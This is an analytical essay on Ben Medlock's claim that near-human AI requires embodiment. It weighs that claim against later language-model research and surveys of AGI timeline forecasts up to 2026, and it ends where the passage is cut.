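# Ben Medlock's embodiment argument and what it implies for AGI forecasts and superintelligence risk

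## What Medlock argued in 2014 and 2017

Ben Medlock is a computer scientist who co-founded SwiftKey, which made a predictive keyboard for smartphones. In articles and interviews between 2014 and 2017, he argued that machines will not come near human intelligence without something like a body, and that it was too early to fear human extinction by artificial intelligence (AI). He drew on embodied cognition, the view in cognitive science that thinking depends on the body and its interactions with the world as well as the brain. His resulting claim, here called the embodiment thesis, is that intelligence close to a human's requires a lasting, embodied relationship with an environment.

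The thesis bears on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive and on the danger from superintelligence. AGI is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ on whether physical work counts. Superintelligence is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Medlock used neither term and instead contrasted "narrow AI", which does one kind of task well, with "full AI", which could outsmart people and keep outpacing them.

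### The keyboard and the warning

Medlock took his doctorate at Cambridge in natural language processing. His dissertation, *Investigating classification for natural language processing tasks* (2008), concerns programs that learn from examples how to sort text. He used them to assign topics, filter spam, mask references that could identify people, and find hedging language in scientific papers. In 2008 he founded SwiftKey with Jon Reynolds and Chris Hill-Scott, and its keyboard app reached Android phones in 2010.

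Medlock explained how SwiftKey's word prediction worked in a December 2017 radio interview, KNKX's *A Look At How Word Prediction Software Works*. The crudest method is to count the words a person has typed before and offer the three most frequent, which gets about 10 percent of words right. It works better to count only the words that followed the same context. After "I love", for example, the likely candidates are "you" and perhaps "chocolates". Because people keep writing things they have never written before, SwiftKey also used statistics from many other users. By 2017 the keyboard could predict about a third of English words before the user had typed any of their letters, up from just under a quarter four or five years earlier.

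In an online CV, Medlock describes this product as the world's first mass-market generative language model. A language model is a system trained to predict text, and much larger ones are the basis of today's general-purpose AI. Medlock doubted that programs of this sort would lead to human-like intelligence, though few people had distributed one more widely. When Microsoft (2016) announced that it was buying the company, it said the keyboard was on more than 300 million devices.

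SwiftKey also supplied the prediction software for the physicist Stephen Hawking, whom motor neurone disease had left almost entirely paralysed. On 2 December 2014, Intel unveiled his new communication system, which doubled his typing speed (Intel, 2014). Hawking chose characters by moving his cheek, which a switch on his glasses detected. SwiftKey's software learned from his writing, so he typed less than 20 percent of the characters himself.

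Stephen Hawking's reply to a question about the new system dominated the day's news. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* quotes him as saying, "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." He said such a machine would redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate, and humans, held back by slow biological evolution, could not compete.

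### Three replies to Hawking

Medlock first replied within days, in an interview for the BBC's *Does AI really threaten the future of the human race?*. He welcomed Hawking's intervention and compared the debate to earlier ones about atomic power and nanotechnology. But he advised taking talk of imminent full AI "with a big pinch of salt", because the field had a record of over-optimism and because people underestimate the complexity of the natural world and the human mind. The body hardly comes up in the piece. The closest reference is the reporter's paraphrase that the brain "is formed by the environment in which it exists".

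Medlock then wrote his own article for VentureBeat. It is undated, but he describes Hawking's remarks as recent, so it dates from December 2014 or soon after. In it he made the requirement for a body explicit. Copying the brain's patterns of decision would not be enough, he wrote, because the brain sits within a body and the body inhabits the natural world. A truly intelligent machine "must also inhabit a similarly complex 'body'" and be able to interact with the world in meaningful ways. He named embodied cognition as the source of the idea and changed the subject in the next sentence.

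Most of that article's argument is about complexity, and one passage fits poorly with the claim that AI needs a body. Medlock saw AI's potential in gathering data from diverse sources and building conceptual structures general enough for problems like climate change or cancer. This approach depends on more and better data. He thought it would take a long time, but he did not say it would need a body.

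Medlock made his full case in "The body is the missing link for truly intelligent machines", an essay published in the magazine Aeon on 14 March 2017. He had reached his conclusion about bodies more than two years earlier. The essay added biology and a reason why a body should make a thinker more capable.

### The argument of the Aeon essay, step by step

1. It is tempting to picture the mind as a top layer resting on more primitive machinery. If that were right, engineers could build the top layer alone and skip the flesh. Medlock held that the layered picture is wrong.
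2. Reasoning grew out of the regulation of the body. Here he leaned on the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who wrote in *Descartes' Error* (1994) that nature built rationality on top of biological regulation but also "from it and with it". Medlock suspected that the need to survive in an uncertain world is what makes human intelligence flexible.
3. Because of those bodily needs, people carry a rich model of themselves and their surroundings into every new problem. Most of the hard work is already done, so they can learn from a few examples.
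4. A learning algorithm has no such store, and for it "the process begins from scratch each time". Medlock knew of research on "inductive transfer" (now usually called transfer learning), which reuses what a system learned on earlier data to learn a new task faster. He thought it "questionable" that this would capture anything like the richness of bodily models.
5. Human-like AI is therefore far off, and there is little hope of reaching it unless researchers find a way to give algorithms an embodied relationship with their environment.

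His running example is a cat. A symbolic program of the kind researchers wrote from the 1950s on represents the fact that a cat is an animal as a formula. A learning algorithm might need millions of photographs to recognise cats reliably. A person who thinks of a cat can picture how it moves, hear it purr and feel the scratch coming, and can use all of that when dealing with a real cat.

Medlock's complaint was mostly about how well machines perform, rather than whether a machine that behaves intelligently really understands anything. Earlier in 2014, in City A.M.'s *Meet the magical computing that puts the human into artificial intelligence*, he had described a program from his doctoral research that marked essays, and asked whether it matters that the program does not "understand" them if it is as reliable as an examiner. He applies the same practical standard in the Aeon essay, where he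 argues mainly that algorithms learn slowly and transfer badly, a claim that experiments can settle.

### How well the steps hold

The weaker of Medlock's two biological arguments is that intelligence extends down to the level of cells. He cited James Shapiro, a biologist at the University of Chicago, who argued that cells work "intelligently" to adapt their host to its environment by manipulating their own DNA. As evidence, Medlock offered antibodies, which the immune system makes by rearranging genes, and the figure that at least 43 percent of the human genome consists of DNA that can move from place to place.

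Biologists agree with Shapiro that cells cut, copy and shuffle DNA, and that stress can change how often they do it. Few accept that these changes are directed toward the organism's needs. Jerry Coyne, an evolutionary biologist and Shapiro's colleague at Chicago, was among the idea's public critics. The 43 percent figure is also less impressive than it looks, because nearly all of that DNA is left over from sequences that lost the ability to move long ago.

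Antibodies fit the orthodox account better than Shapiro's. Developing immune cells join gene segments more or less at random, so the body makes an enormous variety of antibodies, most of them useless against any given germ. When an infection comes, the cells whose antibodies happen to bind the germ multiply. Their antibody genes then mutate at a high rate, and the offspring that bind better outcompete the rest. This is blind variation followed by selection within one body's lifetime, and children do not inherit the result. Programmers can copy this procedure without building anything alive.

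Medlock relied little on the passage. He admitted that it is "a bit of a leap" from self-organising cells to "the brainy sort of intelligence", and his argument does not depend on Shapiro.

The argument depends on Damasio's work, which has much better evidence behind it. Damasio's best-known patient, whom he calls Elliot, lost part of his frontal lobes to a brain tumour and the surgery that removed it. Afterwards Elliot dithered over trivial choices and made ruinous business decisions. Damasio traced the trouble to the loss of the bodily feelings that normally mark some options as promising and others as dangerous. Science News' *To have a sound mind, a brain needs a body* presents work like this as showing that a machine with a perfect copy of the brain's circuitry would still lack essential input from an attached body.

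But Elliot went on scoring well on intelligence tests. He could still reason through a problem on paper and list sensible solutions to social dilemmas of the kind he mishandled in life. So the case supports Medlock's argument more strongly for practical judgement in humans than for the abstract reasoning that many people have in mind when they talk about machine intelligence.

The larger difficulty is that steps 1 to 3 describe only how humans came to be intelligent. Evolution built reasoning out of bodily regulation because that was what it had available. Even if all three steps are true, a designer who starts somewhere else may not need the same foundation. To show that any intelligence needs a body, Medlock needs a further premise, that only a body can supply the rich model of the world in step 3. The essay offers little support for that premise beyond the remark about inductive transfer,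 which is hedged with "as things stand".

According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, Alan Turing thought in 1948 that giving a machine a body and letting it learn about the world was probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine. But Turing judged this too slow and impractical, and proposed to see how far one could get with a "brain" that had more or less no body. One can accept Medlock's account of where human intelligence came from and still agree with Turing that the bodiless approach is worth trying.

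In the cat example, a child who recognises cats after meeting two or three has already spent years watching things move, touching them and being hurt by some. The child also starts with a visual system that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years. Comparing the child's "few examples" with the algorithm's millions of photographs leaves out all this preparation. Medlock himself says the hard work came earlier, so the disagreement is over where a machine could get the equivalent. If a large store of recorded text and images is enough, step 4 fails and so does the conclusion.

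### What counts as a body

Medlock never specified what a machine would need in order to be embodied. He put the word "body" in quotation marks in the VentureBeat article, and in the last line of the Aeon essay he asked for "some kind of long-term, embodied relationship" between algorithms and their environment. His wording allows three readings, which would require very different engineering.

The living-body reading is the most demanding. It requires a machine to maintain itself and have its own survival at stake, as an organism does through homeostasis, the regulation of its internal state within the limits that keep it alive. Medlock's appeal to Damasio and his remark about bodily survival suggest this reading. It also has a philosophical tradition behind it. *Artificial bodies and the promise of abstraction*, published in The Philosopher, discusses the phenomenologists' "lived body"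 and considers whether it means "real meat" embodiment, for which no artificial substitute would do, but notes that not every proponent of embodiment goes so far.

The robot-body reading of Medlock's argument is that AI needs sensors and limbs in the physical world but doesn't have to be alive. The VentureBeat article suggests it most directly when it describes a brain inside a body inside the natural world. This is probably how most people understand the claim that AI needs a body.

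The weakest reading, the interaction reading, requires only long-term interaction with an environment, which could be simulated or digital. Andrew Philippides, a professor of bio-robotics at the University of Sussex, describes a similar idea in Farsight's *Embodying artificial intelligence*. He says a machine can have "situatedness", which means being in an environment and aware of it, without a body being important. Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023) go further in *Glamour muscles*. They see no difference in principle between choosing actions in physical space and choosing them in an abstract space such as language. If they are right, a program that acts for months inside a computer network and learns from what happens could, even without limbs, qualify under this reading.

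Hawking's own case is some evidence against the middle reading. He had almost no use of his limbs when he gave his warning, yet nobody thought he had lost his intelligence. Medlock could fairly reply that Hawking had a healthy childhood and still had a living body. But that reply relies on a history of interaction or on life itself, and concedes that a thinker doesn't need working limbs all the time.

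It is unclear which reading Medlock held. His argument favours the living body, because step 2 relies on survival as the explanation. But his conclusion includes the words "some kind of" and requires much less. The looser wording may have been deliberate caution or just the vagueness of a short magazine essay. Anyone testing the thesis has to specify which reading they mean, because evidence that refutes the robot-body reading may not affect the other two.

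### A forecast and a conditional

Medlock also conflates two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is a forecast that human-level AI was a long way off. The second is a conditional, that without embodiment there is little hope of reaching it. If engineers quickly gave machines suitable bodies and human-level AI followed, the forecast would be wrong, but the conditional would stand. If a shortage of chips or money caused a long delay, the forecast would be right, but the conditional would remain untested. If a machine without any embodiment soon matched people, it would refute both claims.

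The forecast and the conditional claim about the body also rest on different grounds. In the BBC interview, Medlock based the forecast on complexity and past over-optimism, and did not mention a bodily requirement. He gave no date for it in any of the three texts; the closest he came was "not for a long time in my view". The conditional claim softened over time. In 2014 he said an intelligent machine "must" have a body, but by 2017 he said there was only "little hope" without one. He never called human-level machine intelligence impossible.

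### Before and after the essay

Medlock's interest in the subject predated Hawking's headline. A conference notice, MEX's *Meet the speakers* (2011), announced a talk by Medlock that would touch on the philosophy of cognition. He also spoke in public between the VentureBeat article and the Aeon essay. The programme for SXSW's *An AI Future* (2015) lists him on a panel subtitled "It's Not What You Think", but does not record what he said. RE•WORK (2016) hosted him in London for an on-stage conversation about start-ups, reinforcement learning and the Microsoft deal, and its summary does not mention bodies.

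Medlock appears to have published nothing on embodiment or AGI after March 2017. In the radio interview at the end of that year he talked mainly about keyboards, though he said that no technology came anywhere near capturing the beauty of creative language. He left Microsoft in late 2017, spent two years as acting chief technology officer of the drug-discovery company Benevolent AI, and then turned to advisory work and philanthropy. *Ben Medlock*, the Cambridge Better Futures Programme's profile of him as a member of its 2025 cohort, describes him as working on a framework for the social effects of advancing AI, including "the opportunity and danger". It is unknown whether the language models of the 2020s changed his mind about embodiment, and it would be unfair to assume that he still holds in 2026 the views he wrote in 2017.

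*SwiftKey Co-founder*, a 2020 article in Mind Matters, used Medlock's essay to argue against what the site called vain hopes for AI. Mind Matters is an outlet of the Walter Bradley Center, which promotes the idea of human exceptionalism. The article quotes Medlock's passages on cells and on inductive transfer at length. It adds that machines do not want anything because they are not alive, and hints that their lack of minds may also matter. Medlock had not gone that far. He wanted researchers to work out how to embody their algorithms, which makes sense only if he thought it could be done.

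## Does general intelligence need a body?

Medlock's argument also requires that only a body can supply the rich model of the world that lets people learn so quickly. This was hard to test in 2017 because no machine had such a model from any source. Researchers can now test language models, but people who study embodiment still disagree about what a body contributes, which affects how to interpret the results.

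### A body as a condition of intelligence

The living-body reading, on which a machine must keep itself alive, has eminent defenders. Markose, Prescott and colleagues (2026) introduce a collection of papers on intelligence in humans and machines in *Narrow and general intelligence*. They write that many of the collection's five editors, who include the neuroscientist Karl Friston, believe the wide scope of human intelligence comes from having to maintain homeostasis in changing and often hostile circumstances. This is plausible as biology, because an animal cannot know which problem will threaten it next and has to be ready for almost anything. A program that only has to do well on data someone has uploaded does not need to be ready in this way.

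Jaeger (2023), who works on the philosophy of biology, argues that living things differ from algorithms in their agency. A living thing makes itself and can therefore set its own goals, while an algorithm gets both its surroundings and its target from somebody else. That may well be true, but Medlock's complaint was that machines learn slowly and are bad at applying what they learn to new tasks, and a machine with no goals of its own might still learn fast.

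The writer Melanie Challenger holds that intelligent action arises from "the imperatives of whole bodies that must preserve their own conditions for existence". Stephen Downes, who quotes her, objects that engineers could emulate the body's nerve signals and send them to a free-standing brain, which would experience them as pain or as wanting a coffee. If he is right, intelligence doesn't require a biological body, though a machine might still need a simulated one to produce the signals.

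One can also value bodies highly without accepting Medlock's conditional. In *The human biological advantage over AI*, Stewart (2024) insists that nobody can manufacture or simulate a central nervous system, but grants that AI may become more capable than people on almost every measure. He thinks we need our bodies to understand suffering, and so to be ethical.

### A body as one route

In 1948, Turing took a less strict view and considered routes to machine intelligence both with and without a body. Brooks reports in *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence* that the robot Turing imagined for his "sure" route had television cameras, microphones, wheels and "handling servo-mechanisms", though Turing noted that even this robot would have no contact with "food, sex, sport". For the route without a body, he suggested five fields: games, learning languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics.

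Brooks, who has spent his career on embodied robots, points to another idea in the same paper, Turing's "cultural search", which holds that people get much of their intelligence from other people. Brooks took this as a reason to build robots that mix with humans, but it is just as good a reason to have a machine read what humans have written.

Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024) propose combining the two routes in *A Call for Embodied AI*. They call embodied AI the necessary next step towards AGI, but would build it on language models, which they compare to a newborn's innate expectations. The machine would also need perception, action, memory and the ability to keep learning.

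The best evidence for the embodiment argument is an experiment on kittens that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. One kitten walked about, and its movements turned a carousel that carried a second kitten past the same sights. Only the kitten that walked developed normal vision. So the animal had to cause the changes it saw. But the experiment concerns how an animal learns to use its eyes, which is very different from learning algebra.

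Paolo and colleagues also understand embodiment broadly. The environment may be "digital or physical", and one of their examples is a network router that senses traffic and adapts to it. So when they call embodiment "necessary", they mean that general intelligence requires interaction with an environment.

### A body as beside the point

Beaulieu and Kriegman argue that a program with a large enough dataset could work out the same causes and effects as a robot, without having to move. The usual case for robots is that a robot chooses what to look at next, while an ordinary program has to accept the data it gets. They reply that this difference affects only efficiency.

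Beaulieu and Kriegman value the way organisms continually remake their own bodies. Their favourite precedent is a device by the cyberneticist Gordon Pask, who grew metal circuits in a chemical solution and supplied energy to those whose output showed some sensitivity to sound. The circuits developed into sound sensors that nobody had designed. By contrast, a language model will work only with language unless an expert modifies it. Beaulieu and Kriegman think machines more like Pask's might solve problems nobody has yet managed to define.

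They therefore reject the robot-body reading and keep part of the living-body one. Their efficiency point also implies that if a body mainly saves data, a machine without one should be able to succeed, but only with an enormous amount of text.

### Starting from scratch

Because of pretraining, Medlock's claim that a learning algorithm begins each new task from nothing is no longer true. A developer starts with a neural network whose internal settings are random and trains it to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a huge body of text. After each guess, a procedure adjusts the settings so that the right token would have been slightly more likely. To predict well, the network has to learn grammar, facts and the patterns of many tasks that people write down, such as a question followed by its answer.

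A user can then put a few worked examples of a new task into the prompt, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its weights. As with Medlock's human learner, most of what the model needs for the task was in place before it saw the examples.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3. The model added two-digit numbers correctly 77 percent of the time with no examples, and 100 percent of the time when the prompt included some solved sums. On three-digit sums, examples raised its score from 34 to 80 percent. It could also use a made-up verb in a sensible sentence when given the definition.

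Prompts can now hold far more than a few sums. The Chinese lab DeepSeek built the models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) to take in a million tokens at once, enough for several long books of examples. Later models also often need only an instruction, without examples. When a problem has no worked solution to copy, the model has to rely on what it learned in training.

GPT-3 is still the clearest case against Medlock. It could learn from a few examples, though it had no body, real or simulated, and had been trained only on text, without interacting with anything. So a machine can learn this way without meeting even the weakest version of his requirement.

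Medlock's defenders can point out that people with bodies wrote the text that language models learn from. A model that predicts what a cat's owner will say about scratches relies on the words of people who have felt them. This seems right, but accepting it means giving up the claim that general intelligence needs a body, because a machine that can learn from other people's experience does not need a body of its own.

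### Knowledge of the senses

The experience a model borrows from human writing might still be thin. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested this on about 4,442 English words. People had already rated each word on seven non-sensory qualities, such as how pleasant or exciting it is, and on how much they experience it through six senses and through actions with five parts of the body. A typical question was how much one experiences "flower" by smelling. Xu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini the same questions. The models kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers asked instead how "human beings" experience each word.

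They then checked whether a model agreed with individual people as well as people agreed with one another.

| Kind of quality | Comparisons (four models) | Model as close to people as people are to each other |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensory | 28 | 16 |
| Sensory | 24 | 4 |
| Motor | 20 | 2 |

The models did worst on movement, which seems to support the robot-body reading, but all six successes in the bottom two rows came from GPT-4, the strongest of the OpenAI models. The living-body reading should predict the worst results for interoception, the sense of the body's internal state, but GPT-4 fell only about a tenth of a standard deviation short of the human benchmark on it. Its largest shortfall was in hearing. The study did not test a model that learned by interacting, so it has little bearing on the interaction reading.

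The researchers collected the OpenAI ratings in 2023, but newer models have not closed the gap entirely. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compares people with 21 models on a more open task, listing properties of abstract concepts, and reports a large and consistent gap. It also reports features inside Google's Gemma models that relate to the senses, movement and internal states, so models may contain more information about bodily experience than they produce unprompted.

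Ordinary training also closes some of the gap. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, gave a small OpenAI model further training on human ratings. On a scale where 1 means the model's ratings arrange the concepts exactly as people's ratings do, its score rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on Dutch ratings raised the score for English words to 0.577. The model improved by learning from more human reports, without a body. But training in a question-and-answer format barely improved its ratings, and Medlock complained about just this kind of poor transfer.

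Researchers at Johns Hopkins University found that people born blind understand, as sighted people do, that two bananas are likely to be the same colour and why, according to the National Eye Institute (2021). In a later Johns Hopkins study, *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 adults blind from birth and 59 sighted adults how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. Half were objects with a reason to be colourful, such as fairy-tale books, and half were objects such as instruction manuals. Sighted people's answers correlated with each other at 0.72, and blind people's answers correlated with sighted people's at 0.59. GPT-4's answers correlated with those of each group at 0.50.

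The blind participants seem to have reasoned their way to the answers. One said that a fairy-tale book is for children and that colours grab a child's attention. Blind people's knowledge does have limits. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study in which only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. Even so, the participants' answers show that a person can reason well about a sense they have never had. This does little to weaken Medlock's argument, because blind people have living bodies and explore the world with their hands.

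Hauptman and colleagues describe their version of GPT-4 as trained only on text, while Xu and colleagues class GPT-4 as a model that also learned from images. If Xu and colleagues are right, GPT-4's 0.50 does not cleanly measure what language alone can teach.

### A child's words and a model's tokens

Medlock's complaint about slow learning holds up much better for pretraining itself. A thirteen-year-old may have heard about 100 million words, according to *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026). DeepSeek trained the larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* on 33 trillion tokens. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 25 trillion words:

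$$\frac{25 \times 10^{12}}{10^{8}} = 250{,}000$$

The model read about 250,000 times as many words as the teenager had heard. Some of that extra text gave it a broader knowledge of languages, programming and trivia than any person has. The difference is still huge, as one would expect if Beaulieu and Kriegman's argument is right.

Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who doubts that text alone can lead to human-level intelligence, replies that words are a small part of what a child takes in. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second, for a total of roughly 10<sup>14</sup> bytes. DeepSeek's tokens, at three or four bytes each, come to about the same, so by this count the child is not short of data.

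But children blind from birth miss nearly all of that visual data, and they still learn to talk and reason. Hauptman and colleagues cite the case of Kelli, a blind four-year-old who knew that colour belongs to physical objects and that only eyes can detect it. So the quantity of visual data cannot explain why children learn so quickly. Touch, conversation, or a brain that evolution has partly prepared might explain it.

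In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained small language models only on transcripts of everyday speech recorded around young children in 20 English-speaking families, about 2.8 million tokens. Their best model chose the grammatical sentence over the ungrammatical one 67 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. On tests of basic knowledge of the world, such as which event is plausible in a given situation, the models scored about 50 percent, which is chance.

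The experiment can't establish that children get their grammar from words and their knowledge of the world from their bodies. The recordings hold far fewer words than a child hears, and the models read the transcripts without seeing the video. Feng and colleagues also list the models' design and training method as possible causes of the data gap. The result is compatible with all three readings, and with the view that engineers haven't found a good enough learning algorithm.

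### Set problems and open-ended work

Machines without bodies have done well in most of the fields on Turing's list, though one would expect them to stall somewhere if intelligence depended on a body. In *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Bennett (2025) describes how DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the world champion at the board game Go and how the company's AlphaGeometry solves geometry problems. Stewart judges that AI systems already read, write and translate better than most people.

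Bennett thinks a mind can't be separated from its body and surroundings, and he identifies the need for large amounts of data and energy as today's bottleneck. But he also expects AGI to combine several tools, and one of them, search, doesn't need a body. AlphaGo added search to its neural networks to try out possible moves methodically.

AlphaGo and AlphaGeometry are narrow AI, which Medlock never said needed a body. A language model is a fairer test, because one system covers many fields. DeepSeek trained separate experts in areas such as mathematics, programming and work as an agent, and then combined their skills in a single model. This breadth counts against the living-body and robot-body readings, at least for abstract reasoning. It doesn't count against the interaction reading, because DeepSeek trained the experts partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and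 is scored on how well they worked. That could be called a relationship with an environment, though Medlock would probably have considered it a limited one.

Solving set problems is also a small part of what people do. In open-ended work, language models can stop at a first attempt, fail to identify which finding matters and favour their own output over better work by humans. Paolo and colleagues point to another failing, confabulation, in which a model produces plausible but false information. They attribute this to models not really caring about the truth, and think that an agent that had to maintain its own existence would learn to value truth.

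None of this work requires arms or legs, so the failures don't support the robot-body reading. They offer more support for the living-body reading. A model that does well on set problems but fails to identify which findings matter is a little like Damasio's patient Elliot, who did well on tests but made bad decisions. That sort of judgement may need something like feelings.

Lack of practice would explain these weaknesses at least as well as lack of a body. A computer can check a proof, so developers can reward a model for thousands of correct ones. Nobody has an automatic check for whether a report stresses the right point, so models get much less practice at judging that. Their tendency to settle for a first attempt also looks like inexperience with long projects, where a poor start causes trouble weeks later. More practice of that kind would mean more interaction, but it could all take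 place on a computer.

### Adding eyes and hands

The most direct test is to give models some of what a body provides and see whether their general reasoning improves. Vision does help models judge visual qualities. In a study of word ratings by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for the qualities people associate with sight. The strength of that association accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in GPT-4's gains, compared with 26 percent for Gemini's gains over PaLM. But the models in each pair differed in more than their access to images, and word ratings are a poor guide to reasoning.

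The BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train models on at most 100 million words, offers a small-scale test. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), the contest may include a track that adds other kinds of data, such as images, and one where a small model learns by interacting with a larger one. In the 2024 round, no entry that combined images with text beat the organisers' baselines.

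The evidence for action is stronger. In *Play to Generalize* (2025), Xie and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on simple arcade games such as Snake. The model then did better on tests of visual mathematics and university subjects, though the games contained no equations or worked solutions. This supports the interaction reading, but only as a claim that interaction helps, and the model improved without a physical body or a life to lose.

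A proper test of the robot-body reading would train two large models on the same text with the same computing power, give one of them years of robot experience as well, and compare them on law, medicine and mathematics. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Engineers have mostly worked in the other direction, building robot controllers on models first trained on text and images.

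## What the thesis implies for AGI timelines

Medlock considered human-level AI "very far" away and its dangers "a long way off", but he gave no year or probability. This makes his forecast hard to score. Forecasters often use the Brier score, where $p$ is the stated probability of an event by a deadline and $o$ is 1 if the event happens in time and 0 if it doesn't:

$$\text{Brier score} = (p - o)^2$$

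A person who gives AGI a 5 percent chance of arriving by 2030 will get a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0025 if it doesn't arrive by then, and a nearly worst-possible score of about 0.9 if it does.

Scoring Medlock's forecast requires translating his words into dates. He was certainly right that full AI was not imminent in 2014, because twelve years later machines still fail at much of the open-ended work that people do. But a reader told in 2014 that there was nothing to fear "for a long time" would hardly have expected AGI within fifteen years. It would therefore be fair to call the forecast wrong if AGI arrives before about 2030 and right if it arrives after 2040. Anything in between would be arguable.

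### Was AI's history one of over-optimism?

In 2014 Medlock expected a long wait for AGI mainly because the field had a record of over-optimism. His chief example was Turing, who, according to Medlock's VentureBeat article, thought truly intelligent computers would exist by the end of the twentieth century.

Turing made a narrower prediction in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He thought that in about fifty years a computer would do well at an imitation game, in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. After five minutes, an average questioner would have no more than a 70 percent chance of getting it right. Turing also expected that by the end of the century educated people would talk of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them.

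No machine managed this by 2000, so Medlock has a point. But in a 1952 BBC radio discussion, when the mathematician Max Newman suggested that it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, Turing agreed and said it would take at least 100 years. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) judges that machines have already "effectively passed" the Turing test. If that holds for long, unrestricted conversations, machines passed the hard version of Turing's game sooner than he expected, even though they took longer than he predicted to pass the easy version.

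Other pioneers fit Medlock's description better. Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Old polls collected in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) show that the wider field was more cautious. In 1972 Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take to reach adult human intelligence. Almost nobody chose ten years or less, and the most popular answer was more than fifty. At a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41 percent of voters said machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 percent said it would never happen.

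More recent forecasts have erred in both directions. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The respondents expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker in about six years, but no robot could by 2022. They thought AI would need 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics contest, and 43 years to do publishable mathematical research routinely and without help.

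Mathematical results are arriving much sooner. According to Smith (2026), in *AIhub monthly digest*, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 that AI had mostly produced. One proof does not meet the 43-year milestone, because AI must also come up with the theorems, but it is a startling result for the tenth year. It also settles the original Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. A year earlier, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or help solve one of these problems by 2040.

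This record fits Medlock's argument poorly. If a forecaster in 2016 had moved every date back to correct for the field's optimism, the change would have improved the forecast for laundry but worsened the one for mathematics. The pattern does fit the idea that bodies are hard to engineer, but that idea differs from Medlock's thesis, because AI improved at mathematics without first getting better bodies.

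### What the surveys asked

Medlock wrote his essays in a period when researchers were also polling experts about when AGI would arrive. Müller and Bostrom wrote to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied. They asked when a machine would be able to carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median estimates were a 10 percent chance by 2022, 50 percent by 2040 and 90 percent by 2075.

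In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2017) objected that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI researchers, while 72 had attended a conference on AGI. The objection matters because the leading researchers' median year for even odds was 2050, compared with 2040 for the conference group.

Grace and colleagues set a harder test, in which machines must do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Their respondents gave even odds of this happening within 45 years, by 2061. Some respondents were instead asked when machines could take over every occupation, and their answer was 122 years. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two answers should be close, but the change of wording moved the date by 77 years. A later survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), repeated the "every task"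 question in 2023, and the answer was 2047, compared with 2060 a year before.

The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a poll conducted in April and May 2026. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The institute defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90 percent of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

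| Survey | Year asked | What machines must do | Physical work counts? | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Most professions, at a typical human's level | Partly | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | Every task, better and cheaper | Yes | 2061 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | Every occupation, better and cheaper | Yes | 2138 |
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | 2023 | Every task, better and cheaper | Yes | 2047 |
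| Forecasting Research Institute | 2026 | Every mainly non-physical occupation, at the 90th percentile | No | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

The 2026 dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median panellist gave an 80 percent chance. Without that condition, the chance of AGI by a given date is 80 percent of the conditional forecast, so it reaches 50 percent when the conditional forecast reaches $0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5$ percent. The experts' conditional forecast was 50 percent before 2050 and 75 percent before 2065, which puts their overall even-odds date in the late 2050s. This conversion is rough because the medians come from different people's answers.

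The 2026 experts gave a later date than the 2023 researchers, even though the 2026 test excludes physical work, which should make the date earlier. The groups differ, and the 2026 test is stricter in other ways, so the difference between the dates doesn't show how many years requiring physical work adds to a forecast.

The 2026 panel's forecasts may also be too slow. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete 80 percent of the time, based on how long they take humans. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the poll opened, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the poll closed, METR credited Anthropic's Mythos model with 3.1 hours.

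### When the definition supplies the body

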